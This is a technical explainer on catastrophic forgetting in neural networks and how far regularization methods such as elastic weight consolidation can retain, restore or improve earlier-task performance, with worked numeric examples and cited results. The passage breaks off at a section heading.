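# Regularization against catastrophic forgetting: limits on recovering earlier performance, and where it still helps

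## Catastrophic forgetting, the defences against it, and how earlier performance is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. For example, a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cars and lorries may soon do little better than chance on cats and dogs. Forgetting is the main difficulty in continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the earlier data.

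Catastrophic forgetting makes it expensive to update a network after a long training run. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), training on new data alone damages what the network could already do, so practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data.

Regularization methods defend against forgetting with fewer resources. They add a term to the training loss (the error score that training reduces), and this term grows as the network moves away from its state after the earlier tasks. Such a term might slow the loss of an old skill but be unable to restore a lost skill or improve an old one. Whether that is right depends on what counts as recovering earlier performance, and the usual score combines several different things.

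### How training on a second task overwrites the first

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the computer measures the loss on a batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight a little way downhill. With weights $\theta$, step size $\eta$ and a second task B, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_B(\theta).$$

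The first task, A, appears nowhere in this. If a weight served A and moving it helps B, it moves.

A model with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 on the input (1, 1). Gradient descent moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). Task B is to output 3 on the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects that output, so training moves $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gets B right, but on A it gives 4 instead of 2. Yet the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, and training on the two examples together would find them. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a full-sized network that forgets under sequential training can also learn both tasks when the examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

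A little calculus gives the size of the damage. If the weights move by $\delta$, the loss on A becomes approximately

$$L_A(\theta) + \nabla L_A \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_A\, \delta,$$

where $H_A$ describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. At the end of training on A the weights sit near a minimum, so the middle term is about zero and the last term cannot be negative. To this approximation, then, any move away from the minimum either leaves A's training loss alone or raises it. The argument covers training loss only. What people care about is error on new test examples, and the weights that minimize the one need not minimize the other. A later move can therefore lower the test error on A, at least in principle.

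In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that training a network on a new task could make it fail completely at an old one. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by 15 rounds the network could answer none of them. Researchers had expected some interference from the start, but Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

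The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that study on a network, and it forgot the first pairs abruptly. Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of abrupt forgetting in 1990 across several network types and input sizes.

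French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of weights that all the patterns share. This sharing also lets a network generalize to new inputs and cope with degraded ones, so designers cannot simply remove it. Two groups showed in 2013 that deep networks, which are later and larger designs, forget too.

### Four families of defence

Two of the main defences are regularization methods in the sense used here, and both have the form

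$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda P,$$

where $P$ is the preservation term and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each needs an anchor, a stored copy of the weights or of the whole model, for the term to pull towards.

With a weight penalty, $P$ grows as the weights move away from their stored values. Most versions penalize changes to some weights more than others. The best known, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), scales each weight's penalty by an estimate of how much the earlier tasks depend on that weight. EWC needs no old data once it has those estimates.

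Distillation penalizes changes in a model's outputs rather than in its weights. The old model serves as a teacher, and the penalty grows as the new model, the student, gives different outputs from the teacher on a chosen set of inputs. A popular version, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), uses the new task's inputs. In an experiment in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), that meant using pictures of 2s and 3s to preserve a network's ability to recognize 0s and 1s.

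Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. The examples can be stored, or generated by a second network trained to imitate them. A fairly small number can be enough, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. But stored examples take up more memory as tasks accumulate, and they raise privacy concerns in fields such as healthcare (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*).

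The remaining family of defences gives each task its own parameters. One method switches off a different random subset of the network's units for each task. At the extreme, each task gets a separate network, which prevents forgetting entirely. But then training on one task can't help with another, and someone must specify which network to use for each input.

The distinction between distillation and replay is not clear-cut. Van de Ven and Tolias classified LwF as replay, whereas the 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues treats it as regularization. For recovering earlier performance, the source of the target answers is what matters. Stored examples can carry their true labels, while distillation uses the earlier model's outputs as targets, whether or not they are correct.

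### Three conditions for the same test

How badly a network seems to forget depends heavily on how it is tested. Split MNIST, a standard example, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose a network has trained on all five in order, and the tester now shows it a picture of a 4.

In a task-incremental test, the tester tells the network which pair of digits the picture comes from, such as 4 and 5, and the network must choose between the two. In a domain-incremental test, the network isn't told the pair and must decide only whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which for these pairs means even or odd. In a class-incremental test, the network must identify which of the ten digits it is. It must then tell a 4 from a 5, and also from digits such as 2 and 9, which never appeared alongside it in training.

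Van de Ven and Tolias ran all three versions with the same small network, 20 times each. The figures below are average test accuracies over the five tasks for a network with no defence and for one trained on data from all tasks so far.

| Condition | Question about the picture of a 4 | No defence | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is it a 4 or a 5? | 87.19% | 99.66% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 59.21% | 98.42% |
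| Class-incremental | Which digit from 0 to 9? | 19.90% | 97.94% |

When all the data is available, the conditions differ by less than two percentage points. When the tasks are learned in sequence with no defence, the same training appears to cause only some forgetting in one test but severe forgetting in another. The 19.90% is almost exactly what a network would score by getting the last pair of digits right and every earlier digit wrong.

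Telling a model which task it faces can reveal much of the answer. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) observe in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if a task contained only one class, naming the task would give the answer. The task-incremental condition also allows a separate network for each task, which makes forgetting easy to avoid. The harder aim is for tasks to help one another. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) kept the same three categories in *Three types of incremental learning*. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" means little without knowing which category it was tested in.

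### The accuracy matrix and backward transfer

To follow old tasks over time, researchers usually fill in a table, the accuracy matrix $R$. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ just after the network has finished training on task $i$. The diagonal therefore holds each task's score when the network first learned it, and the bottom row holds the final scores. From this table Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the average backward transfer over $T$ tasks:

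$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

The measure is the average, across the old tasks, of the final accuracy on each task minus the accuracy just after learning it. The last task is excluded because no training follows it. A negative value means that later training hurt the old tasks on average, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. A positive value means that they improved on average. The measure is still in use. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) has the same formula, and *FreeMOCA* (2026), on the analysis of malicious code, derives its scores from the same kind of matrix.

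Here is an invented case with three tasks, each a choice between two classes, so that guessing scores about 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | On task 1 | On task 2 | On task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| After training on task 3 | 80 | 88 | 92 |

Task 1 ends 10 points below its first score and task 2 ends 3 points above, so BWT is (−10 + 3)/2 = −3.5 points. Task 1 lost 30 points and then regained 20, but a reader who saw only the BWT might think the network had slowly lost a little on every task.

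"Recovering earlier performance" can thus mean three things. A network retains a score if it keeps it throughout, as it would have on task 1 with 90 in every row. It restores a score if it regains it after a loss. This happened in part on task 1, and full restoration would have been 90, 60, 90. It surpasses a score if it ends above the level it reached when it first learned the task, as it did on task 2 with 88 against 85. The suspicion is that regularization can retain a score but not restore or surpass one, so a test of it must distinguish the three.

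BWT cannot always do so, because its formula uses only the diagonal and the bottom row of the table. A drop followed by a partial recovery can therefore give the same BWT as a small loss that never reversed. If the 60 in the table were a 90, the task 1 score would hold steady through the second task and fall by 10 points during the third, but BWT would still be −3.5. Similarly, scores of 90, 60, 90 and 90, 90, 90 both contribute zero.

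Interpreting BWT also requires knowing how accurate the network was just after learning each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass through the data. Plain sequential training finished with an average accuracy of 53% and a BWT of −8 points, and EWC with 55% and −19 points. By BWT alone, EWC forgot more than twice as much as plain training. But adding the losses back gives an average accuracy just after learning of about 61% for plain training and 73% for EWC, so EWC started from a higher level and still finished slightly ahead despite losing more.

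### Measures that catch more of the path

Several groups have tried to fix this. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages the change in old scores after every task instead of only at the end, so the 60 counts. It splits the result into "remembering", which is 1 minus any net loss, and "positive backward transfer", which is any net gain. The paper tests these measures on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ten classes arriving at a time. A network that retrained on all the accumulated data had a positive backward transfer of 0.067. EWC, LwF and another weight penalty had none, and their remembering was between 0.96 and 0.98.

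The regularized networks' good retention and zero positive backward transfer support the suspicion less strongly than they appear to, because the metric averages the changes across tasks before separating gains from losses. In the invented matrix, the average change is (−30 − 10 + 3)/3, or about −12 points, so positive backward transfer is zero even though task 2 improved. The zeros in the experiment therefore rule out a net gain across tasks, but not gains on some of them.

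Chaudhry and colleagues compare the current score with the best earlier score, not the first. In their example, accuracy on a task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. BWT would record a loss of 0.2, whereas their measure gives 0.3 because it includes the improvement to 0.8 that later training undid. However, their measure does not capture a drop that is followed by a recovery. In the invented matrix, the score on task 1 dips to 60 before ending at 80, but the measure gives a loss of only 10 points because the best earlier score is 90.

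The lowest score does show the dip. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) records the minimum accuracy each old task reaches after the network has learned it, and averages those minima. It tests after every training step, since a score can collapse and recover between two rows of the matrix. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, with replay as the defence, the average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the average minimum was 0.5%. Testing only once every thousand steps put that minimum at 3.6%, so even fairly frequent checks understated the collapse.

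They call this temporary drop the stability gap and explain it by how the gradients change after the switch. When a new task begins, the network has just finished fitting the old examples, so replaying them produces almost no gradient and the new task mostly determines the first updates. Once those updates have worsened performance on the old examples, replaying them produces a strong gradient again and the network relearns them. At least part of the old-task performance measured at the end of each task had therefore been lost and relearned. Better replay may not remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), old-task performance still dropped severely at the switch even when the training loss was an ideal approximation of the joint loss on old and new tasks.

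Earlier performance may also be easier to restore than a low score suggests. French describes an older measure, "savings", the time a network needs to relearn the old material. Networks whose answers suggested they had forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases of more severe loss. So a collapsed score does not prove that the weights retain nothing of the old task. But the networks in those experiments relearned from the old examples, which training with a weight penalty does not use.

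De Lange and colleagues also found the stability gap with EWC and LwF. At the first step of a new task, the network is identical to its anchor, a copy from before the drop in performance, so the preservation term is zero and has no effect. Only once the weights or outputs have moved does the term begin to pull them back toward the anchor.

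## Weight penalties: what they pull the network back to

The suspicion that regularization can preserve an old skill but never improve it has an argument behind it. Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, trained a network on recordings of spoken digits with generated replay, and its accuracy on some earlier digits rose as new ones arrived. They argued that a regularization method could hardly produce such a rise. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

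1. Once the old data has gone, all that a regularization method keeps of the old task is the network's own solution to it, either the weights it ended with or the answers it gave.
2. The preservation term is smallest when the network reproduces that solution exactly.
3. So the term gives no credit for doing better on the old task than the stored solution did. Any departure from the solution adds to the loss, whether it helps the old task or harms it.

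Mundt and colleagues concluded that improving an old task through regularization is "unlikely, if not entirely unachievable". They were right to hedge, because the three steps describe only the preservation term, while the network trains on the sum of that term and the new task's loss. The new loss may push the weights somewhere that happens to suit the old task better, and the preservation term will penalize that move without necessarily preventing it. Two sentences later they drop the hedge and describe regularization as "without the possibility of surpassing previously reached performance", which does not follow from the three steps. They also grant that performance on some tasks is good enough from the start that no improvement is needed.

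The discussion so far concerns surpassing an old score. But a method's ability to restore a score that has already dropped depends on whether it stored its anchor before or after the drop. The mathematics of EWC shows why.

### How EWC turns an old task into a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so they reasoned that there is probably a good solution for task B near the solution for task A, and that a penalty can keep training near the task A solution.

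To decide which moves count as leaving the neighbourhood, they used probability theory. Suppose the right weights are unknown and the data is evidence about them. The posterior is the probability distribution over weights given the data seen so far. For tasks A and B with data $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

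The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss, which is easy to compute. The second is the posterior after task A, which contains all the information from A's data. If we had the exact posterior, training on B alone with this term would have the same optimum as training on both tasks together. But nobody can compute it for a large network, so EWC approximates it.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the approximations. Training on A ends at weights $\theta^*_A$, where the slope of $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$ is zero. Close to that point the function is roughly a bowl:

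$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^{\top} H (\theta - \theta^*_A) + \text{constant}.$$

This is the same expansion that gave the size of the damage when training on B moves the weights. It amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on $\theta^*_A$. The curvature matrix $H$ is expensive to compute, so EWC substitutes the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions react to each weight. The computer can obtain it from first derivatives alone, and near a minimum it matches the curvature if the network's predictions are nearly perfect. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number $F_i$ per weight. Finally, it replaces the number of training examples, which should multiply the Fisher term, with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. The result is

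$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

The penalty approximates task A's loss and is accurate only near $\theta^*_A$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare it to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

Keeping only the diagonal can make the penalty resist changes that would not harm the earlier task. In the two-weight model of forgetting, task A was to output 2 on the input (1, 1), task B was to output 3 on the input (1, 0), and training on A stopped at the weights (1, 1). If the loss is half the squared error, moving the weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ raises A's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$. Raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 2 therefore leaves A's loss unchanged, and it reaches (3, −1), which solves both tasks. The diagonal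 version of the penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$, penalizes both changes. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B then stops at (2, 1), where the model outputs 3 on A instead of 2, and 2 on B instead of 3. With the full matrix, training would have reached (3, −1), but for a network with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries.

Even so, the diagonal penalty works much better than treating all weights alike. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on versions of the MNIST digits in which each task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way. With plain training, accuracy on the first task kept falling as new tasks arrived. An equally strong penalty on every weight protected the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly. EWC allowed it to learn the second and keep the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work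 in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that EWC protected the first task best, though the network sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well, and they could not match the original accuracy.

Two other well-known methods use the same kind of penalty but measure each weight's importance differently. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) summarizes both. Synaptic intelligence (SI) tracks how much each weight contributes to reducing the loss during training on the task. Memory-aware synapses (MAS) measures how much the size of the network's output changes when a weight changes slightly. *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that the measures in EWC, SI and MAS are closely related.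 The differences hardly matter for the preservation argument, because they affect only how strongly the penalty pulls each weight back, not the value it pulls the weight toward.

### Which way the penalty pushes

For a single weight, the gradient of the EWC penalty is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size $\eta$, so the penalty's share of each step is

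$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1 - a_i)\,\theta_i + a_i\,\theta^*_i, \qquad a_i = \eta\lambda F_i.$$

This is a weighted average of the weight's current value and its stored one. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, identify this repeated averaging as the way quadratic penalties prevent forgetting. The averaging works smoothly while $a_i$ is below 1. Above 1, the step overshoots the stored value, and above 2, the weight ends up farther from that value than it started, which may be why Loke and colleagues saw training diverge at some very high values of $\lambda$.

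$F_i$ is an average of squared gradients, so it is never negative, and the penalty never pushes a weight away from its stored value. Squaring also discards the gradient's sign, so $F_i$ measures how sensitive the old task was to a weight, but not whether raising or lowering that weight would have helped. A better solution to the old task could lie a short distance away, and nothing that EWC stores would indicate the direction. EWC stores the importances as well as the weights, which is slightly more than the first step of the argument allows, but the importances are of no use for finding an improvement.

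If a score on an old task rises under EWC, the cause may well be something other than the latest penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a game-playing agent on sets of ten Atari video games, one game at a time. They scored it on a scale where 10 meant at least human level on all ten. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never managed to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several. But the schedule returned to each game several times, and the scores with and without EWC began to separate only when the agent went back to games that EWC was already protecting. Practice on old games contributed to that success, so the experiment is evidence that EWC retains skills between practice sessions, not that it restores lost ones.

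### One anchor or several

When a third task arrives, EWC has two old tasks to protect. It can keep a separate anchor for each or use a single anchor for both, and this choice determines whether the penalty can restore lost performance.

An invented example with one weight, $w$, shows the difference. Task 1 has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task 2 has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The two curves are equally steep, so the weight's importance is 1 for each task, and $\lambda$ is also 1. Training on task 1 takes the weight to 0. Training on task 2 then minimizes

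$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2,$$

and stops at 0.5, halfway between the two optima. Now suppose that the third task does not depend on this weight at all, so that only the penalty can move it.

With a single anchor, EWC stores the latest value, 0.5, and adds up the importances, which gives the penalty $(w-0.5)^2$. This penalty is lowest at 0.5, where the weight already is, so the weight stays there however long training lasts. Because the anchor was stored after task 1 was damaged, the penalty preserves the damage. With two anchors, one at 0 from the end of task 1 and one at 0.5 from the end of task 2, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.5)^2$. This is lowest at 0.25, so the weight moves halfway back to where task 1 left it.

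| Point in training | Weight | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After task 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| After task 3, one anchor | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| After task 3, two anchors | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.28125 | 0.3125 |

A weight penalty can restore part of a lost score without any old data if it is anchored to weights saved before the loss. It could not raise the task 1 score above its first result, because the penalty for that task is lowest at the original solution.

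But the restoration more than doubles task 2's loss and raises the sum of the two losses. Huszár explains that 0.5 was already a compromise, because the weight reached it while the first penalty was pulling it towards 0. Keeping that penalty and adding a second one at 0.5 therefore counts task 1 twice, which in general biases the network towards the tasks that came first.

Huszár's alternative uses a single anchor at the latest weights. In this example, the two task losses add up to $(w-0.5)^2$ plus a constant, so the single penalty reproduces their combined effect exactly. If a third task has a loss of the same steepness with its minimum at $c$, the single anchor leads to $(0 + 1 + c)/3$, just as training on all three tasks together would. Two anchors lead to $(0 + 0.5 + c)/3$, as if task 2 had its minimum at 0.5. Under a single anchor, a new task can bring the weight back to 0 if $c$ is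 −1, but it is the new task's loss that moves the weight there, against the pull of the penalty.

Whether the failure to return to 0 is a defect depends on why task 1 got worse. Here the two tasks need different values of the same weight, so learning task 2 had to make task 1 worse, and reversing that would make overall performance worse. In the two-weight model, the decline in task 1 was avoidable. The diagonal penalty stopped at (2, 1), which has errors on both tasks, although (3, −1) solves both. The next single anchor would be (2, 1), so the penalty would then pull the weights back toward those errors.

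Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that, for a third task, EWC would keep the weights close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, using either two penalties or one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. The sum is indeed quadratic, but in the example its centre is at 0.25, not 0.5. For the Atari games, they added a penalty for each task, anchored at the network's weights at that time. Huszár grants that a higher $\lambda$ for later tasks can offset some of the bias, so experimenters who tune $\lambda$ automatically might never notice it. Both forms remain in use. Loke and colleagues give the formula with one anchor per task, while *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) adopts the "online" version of EWC in response to Huszár's point.

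Separate penalties can also avoid the double counting. Huszár derives a corrected centre for each task by subtracting out the influence of the earlier penalties. In the one-weight example, the corrected centre for task 2 is $(2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0)/1 = 1$, which is that task's true optimum, although the weight never reached it. Penalties centred at 0 and 1 add up to the single anchor at 0.5, so they restore nothing by themselves. Keeping them separate helps when an old dataset becomes available again, because the trainer can drop that task's penalty and train on the real data instead.

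### When the importance estimate is wrong

The importances in the examples so far have matched the true curvature, but in practice they are often far off. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* points out that the original EWC paper did not describe its implementation well and came with no official code. A common choice is the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradient of the loss on each training example, computed with the example's true label. This is a problem because an example the network has learned well produces almost no gradient.

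In the two-weight model, this removes the protection entirely. After training on task A, the model's error on A's only example is zero, so the gradient and both importances are also zero. The penalty is therefore absent during training on B, even though A's loss would rise steeply if either weight moved alone.

Liu and Chang derive the corresponding result for the last layer of a classifier. The importance of the weights leading to class $k$ is the average, over the training examples, of

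$$(p_k - y_k)^2 \times (\text{input to the layer})^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%, the first factor is 0.25. At 90% it is 0.01, and at 99% it is 0.0001. An example that the network has learned to 99% therefore counts 2,500 times less than one on which it is still undecided. And since EWC computes the importances at the end of training, on the training data, most examples may be of the first kind. A larger $\lambda$ would correct importances that were all too small by the same factor, but it cannot correct a ranking of weights that depends mainly on the examples the network learned worst.

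In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) finds the same flaw by considering what training on a new task should leave unchanged, rather than by approximating a posterior. If the loss on each old example should stay the same, the simplest approximation of that requirement is EWC's empirical Fisher penalty. Examples that the model fits well barely contribute to this penalty, although later training can still make the model forget them.

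Using the true Fisher information, which averages over possible answers according to the model's predicted probabilities, would only partly help. For a two-class classifier that is 99% confident, the factor becomes 0.0099, about a hundred times larger than the empirical version but still small because the loss is almost flat at that point. The loss becomes steep farther away, where a quadratic fitted to the flat part underestimates it.

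Liu and Chang say their analysis is the first to find these vanishing gradients in EWC, but an earlier post, *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, had already reported the problem and a small fix. According to the post, existing implementations had made both EWC and SI look significantly worse than they were, at least on some tasks.

Liu and Chang's version, EWC-DR (for "done right"), fixes this by reversing the sign of the classifier's raw scores, called logits, before turning them into probabilities. It does this only when computing the importances, so the network's actual predictions do not change. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. With ten classes, a score of 5 for the correct class and −1 for each of the others, the ordinary factor for the correct class is about 0.0005. After the reversal it is 0.999,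 while the factor for each wrong class is about 0.01.

The tests of EWC-DR were class-incremental, with no stored examples. The network first learned half of the classes, then the rest in ten equal tasks. The table gives the network's accuracy on all classes after the last task. Online EWC accumulates importances across tasks and gradually discounts the older ones. The two ImageNet collections contain photographs from 100 and 200 classes.

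| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.53 | 5.76 | 7.00 |
| Online EWC | 26.36 | 16.12 | 20.03 |
| SI | 11.33 | 4.80 | 4.04 |
| MAS | 29.09 | 13.72 | 15.32 |
| EWC-DR | 44.88 | 58.94 | 31.43 |

On ImageNet-Subset, EWC-DR finished 53 points above EWC when Liu and Chang added the second half of the classes in ten tasks, and nearly 55 points above when they used five. When they split CIFAR-100 into 20 equal tasks, EWC finished at 5.48%, about what a network would score by recognizing only the last five classes. EWC-DR reached 18.00%, so the network still lost most of what it had learned, even with the better estimate.

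MAS avoids the vanishing gradients because its measure does not depend on the network's error. Liu and Chang fault it instead for what they call redundant protection. MAS gives high importance to any class with a large score, positive or negative. A strongly negative score has almost no effect on the prediction, so protecting the weights behind it only makes new learning harder. They state that the reversal avoids this, but their formula suggests that it does not always. If three classes score 5, 0 and −5 and the first is correct, the reversed probabilities give a factor of 1.00 for the first class and 0.99 for the third. The reversal singles out the correct class only when no wrong class scores far below the rest. That may be the usual case with many classes. On CIFAR-100, the weights for a class did stand out when Liu and Chang averaged the importances over all its training images.

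Liu and Chang also trained a model that handles both images and text on four tasks in turn. The second task was to judge statements about pairs of photographs, where guessing scores 50%. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on it had fallen from 72.85% to 52.13% with EWC, but only from 72.77% to 66.51% with EWC-DR. The two methods' accuracy on each newly learned task differed by no more than 0.2 points, so EWC-DR did not retain more by learning less.

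Accuracy on the first task, answering questions about images, changed less steadily. With EWC-DR, it fell from 67.72% to 43.25% after the second task, rose to 54.25% after the third, which was to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, and fell to 33.61% after the fourth. During the third task, the network thus regained 11 of the 24 points it had lost, with only a weight penalty to limit forgetting. As Liu and Chang define the penalty, it pulled the network during that task towards the weights that had scored 43.25%, so the gain must have come from training on the third task itself.

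## When a weight penalty does improve an earlier task

Liu and Chang's network regained some of its lost accuracy on the first task while training on the third, even though the penalty pulled it towards stored weights that scored worse on the first task. This can happen because training stops where the penalty and the new task's loss balance, which is rarely at the stored weights. The balance point can suit the old task better than the stored weights did, because the network learned those weights from a limited number of examples and they were probably slightly off.

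### Two imperfect estimates

Take a model with one weight, $w$. For the old task, the best value on fresh test examples is 1.0, but the training examples were slightly unrepresentative and training stopped at 0.8. If the squared distance from 1.0 measures the test error, the old task starts with an error of 0.04. The new task's training loss is lowest at 1.1, both losses are equally steep, and the penalty has strength 1, so training minimizes

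$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1.1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.8)^2$$

and stops at 0.95. The test error on the old task falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. Meanwhile the loss on the old training examples, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.8)^2$, rises from 0 to about 0.011. Both changes come from the same move: the weight left the value that suited the old sample and came closer to the value that suits the old task.

A different new task can instead make performance on the old task worse. If the new task's loss is lowest at a weight of 0.3, training with the penalty stops at 0.55 and the old task's test error grows to 0.2025, five times what it was. The table adds a third case and shows where the weight would end up without a penalty.

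| New task's optimum | Weight, no penalty | Old test error | Weight, with penalty | Old test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.2025 |

If the new task's optimum is 1.5, plain training makes performance on the old task much worse than it was at the start, while penalized training improves it. Without a penalty, performance on the old task improves if the new optimum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The penalty doubles the width of that range by raising its upper limit to 1.6.

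These numbers are hand-picked, but the averages point the same way. Suppose each task's training data give an estimate that misses the task's true optimum by a random amount, with an average square of $s^2$, and that the misses are independent and average out to zero. Suppose also that the two true optima lie a distance $d$ apart. Plain training moves the weight all the way to the new estimate, so the average error on the old task becomes $s^2 + d^2$, which is never below the original $s^2$. Penalized training ends halfway between the two estimates, and the average error becomes

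$$\frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

This is an improvement whenever $d^2 < 2s^2$. If the tasks have the same true optimum, the error halves, as it would if the old task had twice as many examples. In this model, neither the new data nor the anchor alone gives an improvement on average, but the penalty can give one by combining them.

### The penalty as a substitute for the old data

For quadratic losses, a penalty with the right curvature does the same job as keeping the old data. The bowl that EWC fits to task A's loss is then exact, apart from a constant, if EWC keeps the full curvature matrix $H_A$ and sets the strength to 1. Adding this penalty to $L_B$ therefore gives $L_A + L_B$ minus a constant, and the lowest point is the one that training on both datasets together would find. If $H_B$ is the curvature matrix of the new loss, and the sum of the two matrices has an inverse, that point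 is

$$(H_A + H_B)^{-1}(H_A\theta_A + H_B\theta_B),$$

an average of the two tasks' own solutions, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in which each counts more in the directions where its data are more informative. The sum of the two losses is again quadratic, with its lowest point at the new weights and curvature $H_A + H_B$. The trainer can therefore store those weights and that one matrix and carry on in the same way for any number of tasks.

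In the quadratic case, training with the weight penalty gives the same weights as joint training, which uses all the data together. Joint training is the standard that continual learning methods try to reach, and it can improve performance on an earlier task. In this case, the penalty can therefore improve earlier performance too, not only preserve it.

*Local vs Global Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same equivalence and shows that learning a new task cannot lower the loss on the old training data if the stored weights are at a local minimum and the quadratic approximation is accurate. This seems to contradict the one-weight example, but the improvement there was in expected loss on new examples. The paper explicitly leaves aside the gap between training loss and expected loss.

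If training on the old task reached a minimum, training on a new task with a weight penalty can't reduce the old task's training loss any further, but it can still reduce the old task's test error, which is what backward transfer measures.

The claim about training loss holds fully only for the first task, which was trained without a penalty. A later task normally stops short of the minimum of its own loss because the penalty holds the weights back, so training on another task can still lower its loss. In the earlier example with three tasks, task 1's loss was lowest at a weight of 0 and task 2's at 1, and training on task 2 stopped at 0.5. If a third task's loss is equally steep and lowest at 2, training on it with the single anchor at 0.5 moves the weight to 1. This is task 2's minimum, so its training loss falls from 0.125 to zero.

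### Many tasks with one underlying truth

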